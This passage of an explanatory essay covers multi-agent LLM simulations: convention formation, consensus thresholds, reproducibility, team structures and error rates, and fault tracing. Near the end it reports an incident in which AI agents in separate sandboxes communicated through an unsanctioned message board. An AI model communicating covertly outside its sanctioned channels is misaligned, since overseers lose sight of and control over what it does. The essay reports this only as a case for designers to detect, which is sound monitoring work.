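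The possible end states are those where the shares stop changing. Usually there are two, one for each word, in which every agent remembers only that word. An end state is stable if the population returns to it after a few agents deviate. For most combinations of model and words, one or both end states were stable. When both are stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Each end state has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it.

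The theory also accounts for groups that don't agree. With "less" and "more", both end states were unstable for Llama, so large groups kept using a mixture of the two words.

For this kind of game, a designer can therefore extract a model's table, solve the equation and predict what thousands of agents will do. This doesn't work for a group of five, where chance still plays a large part. The theory also assumes that all agents run on one model and that any agent can meet any other. Sparse networks can change the winner, as Passaro and colleagues found. In a richer version of the game, where agents gave short reasons for their choices, induced bias still appeared and grew with group size. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

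### When every agent sees the whole group

Group size can have a very different effect when agents see everyone's opinion instead of one partner's choice. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that such groups become unlikely to agree above a critical size. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the time to reach agreement rose steeply near that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents.

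In this setting, the probability that an agent adopts one of two opinions is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the lead of that opinion, from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If everyone updates at once, the expected new lead is tanh(βm). Suppose 55 of 100 agents hold an opinion, a lead of 0.10. With β = 2, the lead grows to about 0.20 after one round and continues to grow. With β = 0.5, it shrinks to about 0.05 and then fades away. The dividing line is β = 1.

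As groups get larger, β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to models finding it harder to perceive a weak majority in a long list of opinions. If so, a program could help by counting the opinions and giving the agents the totals.

Larger groups thus make the pairwise game more predictable but can prevent agreement when every agent sees all the others. The two experiments also differ in their models, prompts and rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive. Local contact does not always help agents agree. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), models with downloadable weights mostly failed to agree on a colour unless they could communicate globally. Most of these models formed smaller groups of agreeing agents when they communicated only locally than when they did not communicate at all.

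### Would the same thing happen again?

Most simulated towns have no equation to solve, so the practical way to test whether they are predictable is to run them repeatedly. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world ten times, for a total of 700 hours. Its 50 agents could decide whether to communicate, with whom and on which of three social platforms. Most measures of the network and of individual agents were stable across the runs. In all ten, the agents at first communicated widely and later settled into a small number of lasting pairs.

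That is encouraging for designers who want to predict the overall structure of a society. It is less useful for predicting a single event, such as a vote on a well, which could go either way in societies with the same structure.

The team also swapped agents' memories and personas. Giving an agent another's memory moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than giving it the other's persona did. A designer who writes detailed personas therefore controls only part of what makes the agents different. The rest builds up as the agents communicate and depends on whom they meet.

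Running the same setup ten times doesn't show what happens when the setup changes slightly. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) notes that a small change in one agent's input can alter its message, which then enters other agents' memories and affects what they do. For this reason, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to test their conclusions systematically. In the village, a designer could vary the wording of the question and the model as well as the speaking order, and run each version several times.

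### Containing errors in teams

The study that kept prompts, tools and computing budget constant is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Its expanded 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The tasks include financial analysis, web research, planning in the game Minecraft and fixing software. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

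- *Independent* agents work separately, and the program joins their answers without comparing them (many-to-one).
- A *centralized* team has a hub that assigns work to the others and checks what they return.
- In a *decentralized* team, all the agents debate with one another (many-to-many).
- A *hybrid* team has a hub, but its workers can also write to each other.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification |
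|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

In the last column, Kim and colleagues estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text in the agents' logs. The figure for independent teams doesn't mean that they fail 17 times as often as one agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails at 53.4% of tasks. The researchers put the ratio of team to single-agent failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply even smaller ratios, from 0.98 for decentralized teams to 1.18 for independent ones. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the estimate in the last column did not predict success on its own.

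The types of error are more informative. Agents working alone forgot or left out relevant information in 15.8–25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized ones and 8.3% in centralized ones. Checking one another's work evidently helps, and in this study a hub caught slightly more omissions than a debate did. Combining a hub with direct messages led to more misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, which occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized and 3.2% in decentralized ones.

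The best structure depended heavily on the task. A hub raised the average score in financial analysis by 80.8%, because agents could study the news, company filings and business operations separately. In the planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results, and it picked the best structure for 87% of combinations not used to fit it. Predicting actual scores on a new type of task was much harder.

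All of this concerns tasks that an agent can complete or fail. A simulated society often has no final answer for a hub to check, and some errors may be what the designer wants to study. A designer studying rumours would not want a hub to correct Dora when she misreports what Ines said, though a designer of a software team would. A checking hub would also give the village an authority that real villages may lack.

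### Tracing an error to its source

When something has gone wrong, knowing the topology can help to find the cause. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, studied logs of agent teams in which earlier researchers had marked 14 types of failure. They sorted the teams by Guo and colleagues' four structures and found a typical weakness for each:

- In layered teams, information got lost on its way to later stages.
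- In centralized teams, the final checks were missing or wrong.
- With a shared message pool, agents reinterpreted or ignored the original requirements.
- In decentralized teams, agents stepped outside their roles or waited for one another.

In one log, a team with a message pool was building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for interrupted transfers to be supported and checked. The tester could read this request in the pool but instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted in the next review. Each message made sense as a reply to the one before, so a reader can spot the failure only by knowing that the tester could read the request.

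Liu and colleagues then used judge models to identify the failures in 851 logs. A small model's F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.173 across the 14 failure types. When its prompt also included the topology, its usual failure rates and a description of its weak points, the score rose to 0.350. The same information raised a larger model's score only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because that model could already infer the topology from the log.

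It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from topology, because in these 851 logs all the layered teams used the program ChatDev, all the centralized ones used Magentic, and all those with a message pool used MetaGPT. The failure rates in the prompt may therefore be specific to these three programs. In another collection, with planted errors and different programs, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the larger one's from 0.320 to 0.356. With scores this low, a person still has to read the log.

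In the village, how much the designer must read to explain a vote depends on the pattern. Suppose Wim votes against the repair because he thinks the pump is merely getting old. If the news reached him privately, from Ines through Karl and Dora, the designer can compare the three messages and see where "broken" became "getting old". The route is long, but each step has only one message to check. If Wim heard an announcement, the designer has only that message to check. At the end of a 20-message meeting, Wim's prompt contains everything anyone has said, and any of it could have influenced him.

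The log shows which messages Wim had read, but not which ones affected his vote. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find out. One removes a channel between two agents and measures how the result changes. The other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with text of the same kind that contains no information. To apply the second method to Wim, the designer would replace one message at a time and ask for his vote again. This takes up to 20 extra calls for the meeting, and several times as many if his vote varies from one call to the next. It can also miss the cause if two messages made the same point, because replacing either one leaves the other in place.

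### The topology on paper and the topology in use

Li and colleagues point out that a topology doesn't determine which of its channels the agents will use. They therefore analyse an "activated" graph, which includes a channel only if an agent reads a message from it before the run produces its result.

The two graphs can differ considerably. The 50 agents that Alisch and colleagues simulated were free to choose their contacts, but talked mostly in fixed pairs. Calling that society "fully connected" would describe its rules accurately but not the conversations its agents had. In the village, Felix may be allowed to write to everyone but write only to Dora, so he does not help the news reach Wim.

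Roles can also shift during a run. Liu and colleagues built a program that infers the topology from the messages alone. It matched the declared topology in 93.8% of the 851 logs, but in only 76.5% of a second set, where all teams used the same software and neutral names. Most of its errors in the first set involved ChatDev, whose agents are supposed to form a chain. When the first agent took charge more than planned, the program sometimes classified the team as centralized. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because it differs from the declared topology, but it may be a fair description of what the agents did.

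Agents may communicate even where the declared topology has no channel. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had used an unsanctioned message board, although they were in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

A designer can use the harness's log to draw a graph of actual communication, with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's message appeared in the second's prompt. Comparing this graph with the declared topology reveals unused channels and unplanned hubs. The log contains only the messages that the harness delivers, so the graph won't show agents using a shared file as a message board. If the villagers can write to such a file, for example the village accounts, the program also has to record who writes to it and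 who reads it.
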